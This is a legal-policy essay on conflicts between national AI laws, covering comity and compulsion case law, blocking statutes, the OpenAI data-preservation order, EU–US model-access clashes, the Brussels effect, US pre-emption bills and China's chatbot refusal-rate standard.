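Liability also requires a victim, so it suits requirements on model behaviour much better than rules on evaluation and disclosure. If a developer withholds an unreleased model from a government testing institute or omits a result from a published report, usually nobody has an injury to sue over. The catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent could also cause more damage than the company could pay for, so liability would deter it less than the size of the harm would justify.

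## When obeying one government means breaking another's law

A developer that receives contradictory orders from two governments can ask one of them to give way, using two main legal arguments. *Comity* is the restraint a court or regulator shows out of respect for another state's laws and interests. *Foreign sovereign compulsion* is a narrower defence in which the company argues that it broke one country's law only because another government forced it to. American courts have developed both in detail, mostly in cases about price-fixing and about evidence held abroad.

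### What counts as a conflict

The leading American case is *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen state attorneys general accused a group of mainly British reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) of driving certain American environmental insurance policies off the market by agreeing not to cover them. The reinsurers answered that English law allowed this coordination. At the time, federal courts in the western United States weighed seven factors in such cases, including the defendants' nationality and the effect on American commerce. The trial judge dismissed the claims after weighing these factors, but the appeals court weighed the same factors and revived the claims.

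The Supreme Court ruled for the states by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that there was no "true conflict", because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American antitrust law prohibited. Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, would have weighed the interests of both countries and dismissed the claims. A post in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* series, by a former clerk who worked on the case, shows how much freedom that method gives a judge. Two of the factors he used each had one half that favored Britain and another that favored the United States, and Scalia quoted only the British halves. In 2004 the Court called such case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable".

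Under *Hartford*, a developer cannot excuse breaking an American law by showing that foreign law permits or encourages the conduct. Suppose California's Attorney General sues a company for leaving a risk summary off its website. Showing that European law would have let the company keep the summary confidential does not help, because the company needs a foreign law that forbids publication.

### Ordering disclosure despite a foreign ban

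An American court may order a company to produce evidence even when a foreign law prohibits it. In August 1980 a French-built light aircraft, the Rallye, crashed in Iowa and injured the pilot and a passenger. Three people sued the two manufacturers, both owned by the French state, and asked for documents held in France. The manufacturers said that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a 1970 treaty under which courts request evidence through the other country's authorities, and that a 1980 French law made it a crime to disclose technical or commercial information for use in foreign proceedings by any other route.

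The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), ruled that the treaty was optional. It also refused to make plaintiffs try the treaty first in every case. Instead, trial judges should look at the particular facts, and the Court listed five considerations that are relevant to any comity analysis:

1. how important the information is to the case;
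2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether the plaintiffs could get it another way;
5. how far a refusal would undermine important American interests, or disclosure would undermine those of the country where the information is.

The French ban did not change the result. An American court can order disclosure even if the company would commit a crime abroad by obeying. The ban matters only to the extent that its wording and enforcement show that France has a real interest in keeping specific kinds of material secret. The judge in Iowa had noted that France did not seem to enforce its law strictly. The best-known conviction came only in 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer.

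Justice Blackmun, writing for the four justices who dissented in part, feared that judges asked to weigh American interests against foreign ones would favour their own country. A post in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* series concludes that all his warnings about such disputes have come true.

A foreign ban can help more at the next stage, when a company has disobeyed the order and the court is choosing a penalty. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War. Swiss secrecy law prevented it from producing a bank's records, and the trial court dismissed the claim as a penalty. The Supreme Court reinstated the claim because the company had tried in good faith to comply. A developer in this position should therefore ask the foreign government for a waiver early and keep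 a record of the attempt.

### The Vitamin C case

American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing export prices. The makers admitted fixing prices but said Chinese law required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce told the court the same. The trial judge was not convinced, and in 2013 the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. An appeals court, the Second Circuit, overturned the judgment in 2016, ruling that it had to accept the ministry's reading of Chinese law.

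All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that reasoning in 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* page, they held that a federal court should give a foreign government's account of its own law "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. One reason for caution was that China had told the World Trade Organization it had given up controlling vitamin C exports.

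In 2021 a divided Second Circuit panel interpreted the Chinese rules for itself and again ruled for the manufacturers. It found that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices, which created a true conflict with American law, and that comity favoured dismissing the case. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. *Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham law journal, calls the ruling "a grave precedent for American plaintiffs". The former clerk who wrote about *Hartford* objects that American law excuses a company only if it probably faced severe penalties for disobeying the foreign rule and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, and that the vitamin C makers had shown neither.

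The criticism seems right. The majority in *Hartford* stopped its analysis because it found no true conflict, and never said that a court should dismiss every case that involves a true conflict. But the Second Circuit's ruling stands in New York, where many international companies face lawsuits. A clear written command from a foreign ministry would help a developer sued there, but the ministry's informal wish would count for little.

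### Blocking statutes

A *blocking statute* forbids people to obey certain foreign laws, orders or requests for information. The 1980 French law is an early example. The EU's 1996 version, Regulation 2271/96, targets particular American sanctions listed in its annex. Article 5 forbids EU residents and companies to comply with the listed laws. Under Article 4, foreign judgments based on those laws have no effect in the EU. Article 6 lets people who suffer losses from the laws sue whoever caused the damage. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU.

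The regulation's main test was a dispute over phone and internet contracts. Telekom Deutschland supplied these services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank that always paid on time. In November 2018 the United States restored sanctions that punished companies anywhere for dealing with the bank. Telekom, part of a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended the contracts within two weeks. After a Hamburg court ordered it to keep the lines open for the notice period, Telekom gave ordinary notice without stating a reason.

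In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has given the company an order. Telekom did not have to give reasons for ending the contracts, but if the evidence suggested at first sight that it was following the sanctions, it had to prove otherwise. If it could not, a German court could undo the termination unless the effect on Telekom was disproportionate. To decide this, the court had to weigh the aims of the regulation against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses. It could also consider, as a point against Telekom, that the company had apparently never asked the Commission for permission.

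This case shows how a blocking statute, meant to make domestic law prevail over foreign law, can create the conflict between them. Without the regulation, Telekom could have complied with both countries' laws by dropping the bank, because American law demanded this and German law allowed a company to end a customer's contract with notice. American policy would then have prevailed in Germany without a legal conflict. After the EU added the relevant sanctions law to the regulation's annex in 2018, Telekom would break European law if it dropped the bank because of the sanctions and risk American penalties if it kept the bank as a customer.

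Governments create these conflicts on purpose. A company that faces no penalty at home will usually obey the foreign law, and a penalty gives it a reason not to. The penalty also gives the company a possible defense abroad, because under *Hartford* an American court may treat another country's prohibition as a conflict, but not its mere disapproval. This defense is weaker than it looks. Article 5 forbids dropping a customer in order to comply with the foreign law, but Telekom could still drop the bank for purely commercial reasons. An American prosecutor could therefore answer that European law never required Telekom to keep the bank as a customer.

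For AI, the European regulation is so far mostly a precedent. Its annex lists American measures on Cuba and Iran, but no AI law or general export-control law. So a European company that obeys an American restriction on AI models does not breach the regulation today, although the Commission could add to the annex.

China's rules are more likely to affect developers. Two laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, forbid organisations to give data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Under the Data Security Law, officials can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business. If the European AI Office asked a developer in Hangzhou for its training records, the developer would probably need permission from Beijing before it replied. Without that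 permission, it would have to break either Chinese or EU law. If the model's weights were publicly downloadable, the AI Office could still run its own tests, but it would lack the training records.

In April 2026 China also adopted general rules to counter foreign laws applied too broadly outside their own borders. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes the targets as measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security and development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. This definition leaves much more to officials' discretion than the EU's approach, which is to publish a list of the laws it blocks so that companies know in advance which ones they may not obey. Chinese officials have already begun to use such powers. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations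 on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce has issued China's first blocking order against American sanctions. The definition does not exclude foreign AI safety laws, so it could one day cover a demand for a Chinese developer's test results.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI faced this kind of conflict in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing it for copyright infringement, wanted it to keep users' chats as evidence, including chats that users had deleted. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI mentioned "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world that give people a right to deletion. By May it still had not said whether it would set those chats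 aside. On 13 May Wang ordered it to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete, even where privacy laws might require deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

Wang's two-page order does not mention any foreign law or go through the considerations in *Aérospatiale*. This may be partly because of how OpenAI argued. In a letter to the judge the next day, OpenAI (2025) protested that the order made it disregard legal commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations worldwide, but it did not identify any foreign statute. It spent most of the letter arguing that the deleted chats were irrelevant because it already held tens of billions of others. Wang did not change her mind, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT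 to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised the order for overriding deletion rights that the EU and 19 American states protect.

It is less clear that OpenAI faced a true conflict. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased. One exception applies only when EU or member-state law requires a company to keep the data, so an American order does not qualify. Another covers data that is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and does not specify where the claims must be brought. OpenAI could have relied on this second exception, but a regulator could have replied that a copyright case in New York did not make it necessary to keep every deleted chat from Europe. No European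 authority appears to have ruled on the question. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) raises the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but answers only that the company had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

The parties ended the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep most of the data it had already preserved, but not chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to listed web domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like small news sites, and a few have Spanish addresses, so a small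 part of the possible conflict with European law remained.

OpenAI could handle European chats separately from the rest because a log can record where a request came from. Lawyers could have proposed this split in May, but for more than four months OpenAI obeyed the court that could punish it immediately and left unresolved whether doing so broke European law.

### A clash over access to a model

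Access to the model itself is harder to divide. Suppose the San Francisco company has sold its model in the EU for six months. Independent scientists who advise the AI Office warn that the model can plan serious cyberattacks once someone gets past its safety filters, so the AI Office wants to test it without them. The US Department of Commerce, which has already applied export controls to two Anthropic models, orders the company not to give any foreign government unpublished test results or more access than ordinary customers have.

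The Office would probably start with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 allows the Commission to require safety measures, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

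The conflict arises only because the model is on sale in Europe. If the American order had banned all foreign use, the company would have had to leave the EU anyway. If the company had never released the model, the Act's exclusion for research and development would probably have put it outside the AI Office's authority.

The two governments threaten very different penalties. The company risks a fine of up to $60 million under Article 101 for refusing access. American export-control law also allows fines, but a person who breaks it wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years, so executives who live in California will almost certainly obey the American law.

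If the company handed over the model, pleading in the United States that European law compelled it to do so would almost certainly fail. The American antitrust agencies' 2017 guidelines accept the compulsion defence only for conduct that a company can normally carry out entirely inside the foreign state, and reject it for conduct in the United States. Here the company would be sending the model from California. Its opponent would also be the federal government, and American judges are reluctant to overrule the executive branch's judgment on foreign policy.

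The company's better chance is to refuse access and defend itself in Europe. The AI Act contains no compulsion defence. Article 101 punishes developers that act "intentionally or negligently", and a company that refuses on its lawyers' advice acts intentionally. General EU law offers some basis for arguing compulsion. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters accused of fixing prices in Europe pointed out that American law exempted export cartels. The Court of Justice answered that American law did not require such cartels, reasoning much like that in *Hartford* five years later. It therefore did not have to decide whether foreign law that did require them would excuse the exporters. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court said that EU competition rules do not apply to companies whose national legislation leaves them no room to compete. But that case concerned French betting law, and no court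 has applied the same reasoning to a foreign order that obstructs an EU safety inspection.

The Commission would still have a strong reply, because the company could have chosen to stop selling the model in the EU.

A conflicting foreign order is more likely to lower a company's fine than to prevent it. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce it. *Bank Melli* suggests that it would matter how much the company stood to lose by obeying EU law and whether it sought relief through official channels. A company that told the AI Office about the American order at once, applied to Washington for a licence and offered other tests deserves a smaller fine than one that disclosed the order on the last day. The Commission would still resist waiving the fine, because any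 government could then exempt its developers from European inspection by issuing an order.

The two sides have ways to avoid the conflict before it leads to a fine. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission chose American experts who worked in the company's offices, no foreign official would need access to the model. The US government would still have to let the experts report their conclusions to the Commission, which would have to trust an evaluation that its own staff could not repeat. Flying European officials to San Francisco would not help, because American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

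If Washington allows none of this, leaving the EU market may be the only course that breaks neither law. The company would have to leave before the deadline for giving access, because refusing access is itself a breach and the Act has no provision for cancelling a pending request by withdrawing the model. European users would lose the model, though the Commission may want that if nobody can test the model.

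A blocking statute could prevent the company from even leaving the EU market. Suppose the EU responded by adding the American export law to the annex of Regulation 2271/96. The regulation would not bind the parent company in San Francisco, but it would bind an Irish subsidiary that held the contracts with European customers. If the subsidiary ended those contracts to comply with the American order, it would be in the same position as Telekom, and customers could ask a court to reverse the termination. The EU would then be fining the company for staying without giving inspectors access to the model, while forbidding it to leave if the American order was its reason.

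### Who gains from comity

One reason for comity is that the company did not create the conflict and cannot end it. Governments also benefit from restraint, because each will sometimes want the same courtesy. If the AI Office ignored an American secrecy order, Washington would have less reason to respect a French one when it wanted to test a model from the Paris developer Mistral. A government can also give way while conceding little. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model but does not require it to, so the Office could accept a less intrusive test without breaking its own law.

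Critics object that comity rewards the state that legislates most aggressively, and the American cases support them. In *Hartford*, Britain had long allowed its insurance market to operate this way as a matter of policy, but the policy did not protect the insurers because it was not a command. China's price-fixing rules were commands, and the vitamin C makers escaped liability. Requiring a company to face severe penalties similarly encourages governments to threaten them. If one country asks its developers to be careful with foreign inspectors and another threatens them with prison, only developers in the second have a good excuse for refusing an inspection.

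*Aérospatiale* partly meets this objection because it requires judges to consider the interest behind a foreign ban and how the state enforces it, not just its wording. A law that exists mainly to obstruct foreign proceedings gets little weight. But a government can respond by prosecuting more people. The alternative is for judges to weigh both states' interests whether or not either has issued a command. This no longer rewards governments for harsh laws, but it led two courts to opposite answers in *Hartford*.

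The objection is strongest when a ban is meant to defeat another country's rule, and weaker when the ban protects something the government would guard anyway. The American order in the example could be either kind. A government that lets a company sell its model to European banks but hides it from European inspectors seems to be shielding the company more than protecting a secret. But the inspectors are asking for a version without safety filters, which no bank can buy and would be far more dangerous if stolen. A regulator deciding whether to give way could ask Washington whether American testing institutes have that version, and whether a European institute could use it under the same security conditions.

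## Following the most protective rule everywhere

Under comity, a court or regulator has to decide which government gives way. A *most-protective rule* instead resolves the conflict by comparing the laws and applying the one that gives the most protection. European lawmakers use such rules to help consumers, workers and victims of pollution. Companies sometimes follow one voluntarily because making a single strict product costs them less than making several versions. Federations use one to decide how far their states may go beyond national law.

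### Giving the weaker party the better law

If a chemical plant poisons a river and kills the fish in the country downstream, the owner of the fishery can rely on the law of the country where the damage occurred, as in most tort cases. Article 7 of Rome II also lets her, but not the plant's owner, choose instead the law of the country where the plant caused the spill. When the Commission proposed the rule in 2003, it warned that a company could otherwise build its plant at a border and profit from the neighbouring country's laxer law.

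In 2021 a court in The Hague applied Article 7 to Shell's worldwide carbon emissions. Environmental groups had chosen Dutch law, and the court accepted this because Shell set its group policy in the Netherlands. (An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2024 for reasons unrelated to the choice of law.) Releasing an AI model is similar, since the company decides in one place and the effects appear in many. But Article 7 covers only environmental damage. If the EU extended it to AI, the user in Munich could choose Californian law when it was more generous, for instance to seek punitive damages, though a German court could still refuse an excessive award.

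Under Article 6 of Rome I, a consumer keeps the protections of her home country whatever law the contract names, as in the Munich case. Under Article 8, an employee keeps those of the country where he habitually works. In *Gruber Logistics* (2021), Romanian lorry drivers had contracts under Romanian law but said they worked mainly in Italy or Germany. The Court of Justice held that judges had to compare the two laws, and that the minimum wage of the country of work could displace the lower Romanian one. Judges compare particular protections rather than whole legal systems, so a worker can end up with a better combination than either country offers alone.

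Companies also have to tell customers about these rights. In *VKI v Amazon* (C-191/15), an Austrian consumer association challenged the terms of Amazon's Luxembourg company, which sold to Austrians through its German-language website and applied Luxembourg law to every sale. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only Luxembourg law applies, without telling them that they keep the mandatory protections of their own law. An AI developer runs the same risk if its terms say only that Californian law governs its contract with a customer in Vienna.

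Judges can make these comparisons because each rule specifies whom it protects. They could not make them if a user wanted a chatbot's account of a politician's past and the politician wanted it suppressed, because a law that protects one of them harms the other.

### One strict product for every market

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* for the EU's ability to set global standards through the size of its market. The effect is *de facto* when companies design a product for Europe and sell it everywhere, and *de jure* when other governments copy the European law.

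Bradford lists five conditions. The regulating state needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a willingness to make them strict. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, which Bradford calls *inelasticity*. Consumer protection rules meet this condition because a company that moves its head office to Singapore still has to follow European rules to sell to Europeans. The last condition is *non-divisibility*, which Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* includes cases where a company could separate its European business from the rest, but only at a disproportionate cost.

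Divisibility, or whether it is worth keeping a separate version for Europe, matters most for AI. A company follows the strict rule everywhere if the annual cost of following it outside Europe, including lost customers, is less than the cost of keeping a separate European version.

Suppose European law requires the San Francisco company to test whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Europeans use the same weights as everyone else, so one round of tests covers the model worldwide and *g* is close to zero. Now suppose the law also required a visible warning above every answer. If the warning would lose the company $30 million of business elsewhere, and showing it only to Europeans would cost $1 million, only Europeans will see it. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for demands on the model itself and weak for demands on its output.

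The GDPR is the usual example of this approach succeeding. According to Crum, Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and the regulation inspired a Californian law in 2018 and a Brazilian one in 2020. But shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which put them beyond the law's reach.

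In a 2023 book, Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum is sceptical, and points out that the book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model. Privacy and defamation were familiar problems when the EU regulated them online, but governments are still unsure what the main risks of AI are. Crum therefore expects *experimentalist governance*, in which governments try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what works. The EU and other countries would then influence each other's laws.

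### Floors and ceilings in a federation

A federation can decide by statute whether its strictest state prevails. Under *floor pre-emption*, federal law sets a minimum and the states may demand more. American federal health privacy rules, for example, override contradictory state laws except those that protect patients' privacy more strictly. Under *ceiling pre-emption*, federal law also sets the maximum. Since 1976, federal law has barred American states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court relied on this rule to reject the claims of a patient whose heart catheter had burst.

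The EU AI Act mostly stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, but Article 2 lets them keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers.

In the United States, Congress has not set minimum or maximum requirements for frontier AI, so state laws remain in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override them.

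The next serious attempt was a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have moved the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described the plan as a single standard with several enforcers, because state attorneys general could still bring cases.

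Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replied in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn today's floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

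On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 sets a ceiling on state requirements in three areas of catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and which incidents they report. States could still pass general laws that do not target developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill does not fully achieve this, because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which leaves room to argue that California could go on enforcing an existing law.

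ARI objects that the bill would override state laws at once and permanently, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to set up. There is another gap in the bill's definitions, which describe the federal audit as a review of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Suppose the San Francisco company earned $6 billion in that time but spent $4 billion on AI. It would fall outside that definition, and Illinois could probably no longer require its own audit of the company. A ceiling can thus leave a company with fewer duties than before, even when the federal law is stricter for its largest competitors.

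Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, described negotiations in September over a separate Senate bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published a text.

Even if Congress passed one of these bills, the ceiling would limit only American states. A developer would have one set of frontier duties in the United States instead of three, but its duties in the EU and South Korea would stay the same. No world legislature exists to set a floor or a ceiling for countries, although governments could agree on a floor by treaty.

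### Every demand has to be a minimum

Following the strictest rule satisfies every government only if each demand is a minimum. Suppose country *i* requires at least *mᵢ* of something, such as months for which a developer keeps its logs. The developer obeys everyone by choosing

*x* ≥ max(*m*₁, …, *mₙ*).

If some countries also set maximums *uⱼ*, it needs

max(*mᵢ*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*uⱼ*),

and such an *x* may not exist. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If another country's privacy law required them to delete the same logs after three, keeping them longer would satisfy the EU and break the other law.

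The developer has to find the strictest law for each requirement separately, because a law that is strict on one point may be lenient on another. The EU applies its heavier duties to smaller models than any American state does, but only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, so a company that follows European law everywhere still has to hire an auditor for Illinois. The most protective rule overall is therefore a combination of requirements that no legislature has passed.

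Exceeding a country's minimum standard also does not help if its government accepts only one way of meeting it. If a law requires a test by a Korean laboratory, a harder test by a British laboratory does not satisfy it.

### The refusal quotas in China's standard

China's rules set both a minimum and a maximum on what chatbots refuse. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, requires a generative AI service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the official filing and testing of these services.

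An appendix explains how to check this with two banks of test questions.

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | 17 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism and several kinds of discrimination | China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among others, plus gender, age, occupation and health |
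| Size of the bank | At least 500, with 20 or more per risk | At least 500, with 20 or more per topic |
| Sample | At least 300 | At least 300 |
| Result needed | Refuses at least 95% | Refuses no more than 5% |

In samples of 300 questions from each bank, a model must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. A cautious developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse everything about Chinese politics. The appendix is only "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter measures given the fierce competition among Chinese companies.

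Suppose another country fines any developer whose chatbot refuses more than 5% of lawful political questions. It counts a request for a speech in favour of multi-party elections in China as lawful, while Chinese testers list the same request among the questions a chatbot should refuse. If both countries tested the same set of questions, a single global model would have to refuse at least 95% of them to pass in China and at most 5% to avoid the fine, which is impossible.

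The two sets of questions would probably overlap only in part. Let *f* be the share of the Chinese bank that the other country protects. If the model answers 95% of the protected questions and refuses everything else in the bank, its expected refusal rate in China is

1 − 0.95*f*.

The test tolerates only a narrow disagreement between the two governments. The expected rate stays at or above 95% only if *f*, the share of questions the other country protects, is no more than about 5.3%. In a bank of 500 questions, 20 questions on one protected topic make up 4%, so the model passes with an expected rate of 96.2%. If the other country protects all the questions on subversion, national image and separatism, they make up at least 12% of the bank, and the rate falls to 88.6% or less.

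No country seems to have a law quite like the second one. The nearest American measure, a July 2025 executive order, calls for truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy, but it does not bind chatbots offered to the public. If a country passed such a law, the developer would need a separate version for mainland China.

### When one protection costs another

Sometimes conflicting laws protect people from different things. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit that compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor needs to know, or at least estimate, the applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data that companies may process only under narrow exceptions, and France is particularly reluctant to allow ethnic statistics. A company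 that wanted to give all applicants the most protection would have to decide whether privacy or a check for discrimination matters more to them.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. Another legislature could reasonably protect privacy more and accept weaker bias tests. The two laws would rank privacy and bias correction differently, and neither would be stricter.

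Transparency and security can conflict in the same way. If a developer publishes how it tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, outside scientists can check the work, but the same details may show an attacker which safeguards are weak. One country might require full publication and another secrecy, both to protect the public from these weapons. California's SB 53 leaves much of this choice to the developer, which may redact passages that would endanger public safety. A developer that publishes as little as SB 53 allows may comply with another country's secrecy rule but still violate a rule that requires full publication.

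### What developers have done

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is an early test of whether developers accept the EU's rules. The voluntary code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

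Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the code and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list in September 2026.

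Signing shows that a company accepts the code for its European business, but not that it follows European rules elsewhere. The safety chapter has the widest reach in practice, because a company that assesses a model for Europe has also assessed the model it sells in Texas. But Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest signatories, published their first frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar order of events in the American states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. Part of the apparent Brussels effect may be governments adopting standards that developers had already set.

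Developers have also avoided strict rules by delaying or restricting releases. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU only in March 2025. Its September 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that others built with the models. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation.

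These cases are weak evidence about AI safety law, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025 and most of the disputes concerned privacy. They do weaken the idea that companies cannot avoid European rules. A developer cannot move its European customers, but it can delay launching in Europe while it earns money elsewhere. Most of the delayed services did eventually arrive, which suggests that the European market was too valuable to give up for long.

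When Italy's privacy authority objected to ChatGPT, OpenAI made some changes worldwide and limited others to the EU or Italy. At the end of March 2023, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. By the time it restored access, OpenAI had given users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training, users in the EU a form to object to the use of their personal data, and new users in Italy an age check.

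In August 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published the most detailed forecast of the AI Act's influence, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for systems sold by large American technology companies that the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring tools.

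Nobody can check that last prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Some governments have copied parts of the Act, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk one, and Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 before postponing it. But Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and the three American frontier laws set their computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The US has also influenced the EU. Crum reported in August 2025 that pressure from the US government and European companies had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act, and the postponement followed within a year. So far, events fit Crum's account of selective copying better than a strong Brussels effect.

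### Exporting one country's values

If developers follow European law in Kenya, Kenyans live with the choices of legislators they cannot vote for. They may get a model later, or pay more for it, because those legislators chose a balance between risk and innovation that suited Europeans.

Defenders of the Brussels effect reply that nobody forces the developer to apply European law in Kenya, and that Kenya remains free to pass its own laws. They can add that without the European rule, a company in San Francisco would decide what was good enough for Kenyans, so Kenyans would not be choosing for themselves either.

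That reply is convincing for safety tests. Kenyans lose little if a developer checks for dangerous capabilities before release, and they share the benefit if it finds one. The reply is weak for rules on content, where a stricter law takes something away from the people it reaches. If developers refused whatever any government wanted refused, the most censorious government would decide what everyone could ask. This already happens to some extent with Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with.

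A strict rule can also be a bad one. Crum cites an argument by Marco Almada and Anca Radu that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, which are too limited for the task. If Almada and Radu are right, every country that copies the Act also adopts this weakness, and fewer countries are left trying other approaches.

Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on common minimums for testing and leaving content to each country. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects some harmonisation among clubs of countries with similar interests, but also resistance, because governments use AI rules to compete with each other as well as to protect people.

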